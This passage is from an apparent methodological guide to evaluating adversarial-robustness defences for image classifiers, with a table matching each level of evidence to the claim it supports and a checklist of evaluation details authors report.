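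Researchers can avoid choosing a setting by reporting results for every one they test. *Fragile Reconstruction* tests five noise levels, from 1% to 10% of the full diffusion process, and reports the accuracy at each. Researchers can also fix one setting for all conditions. In their main editing results, Zhao and colleagues used the same noise level against six kinds of protective perturbation, although another level gave an at least slightly higher peak signal-to-noise ratio against five of them.

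### Matching the claim to the evidence

The table starts with the weakest evidence for crediting a stage. The last row is a separate case, because it involves a proof.

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Saved images, attacked without the defence, passed through the complete pipeline | "The pipeline restored these saved images" |
| The same saved images passed through all four variants | "This stage disrupted perturbations made without knowledge of it" |
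| A new attack on the complete pipeline only | "The pipeline's robust accuracy was at most this high", with no credit to either stage |
| New attacks on every variant, with equal training and the same random images | "This stage raised robust accuracy under these attacks" |
| The same, with controls for blurring, retraining and secret random draws | "These alternatives do not explain the gain under these attacks" |
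| The same result with several kinds of attack, budgets, classifiers, datasets and training runs | "This stage causes the robustness, within the range tested" |
| A mathematical guarantee for each test image | "No perturbation within this budget changes the label of these images", with the probability that the guarantee is wrong |

Carlini and colleagues note that even a robustness guarantee usually covers only specific images. The share of new images that would receive one still has to be estimated from a sample.

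For others to check a claim, the author has to state:

- the distance measure and budget, and what the attacker knows, including the random draws;
- which model the evaluator attacked to make each perturbation, and the format of any saved images;
- how the evaluator chose the images, how many there were, and which ones count in the denominator;
- every attack, with its loss function, steps, step size, restarts, EOT samples and any stand-in gradient;
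- how each denoiser and classifier was trained, which settings the evaluator tried, and on which images;
- the clean and robust accuracy of every variant, with the result for each image, so that readers can count discordant pairs;
- where to find the code and the exact trained weights. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as they did attacking them.
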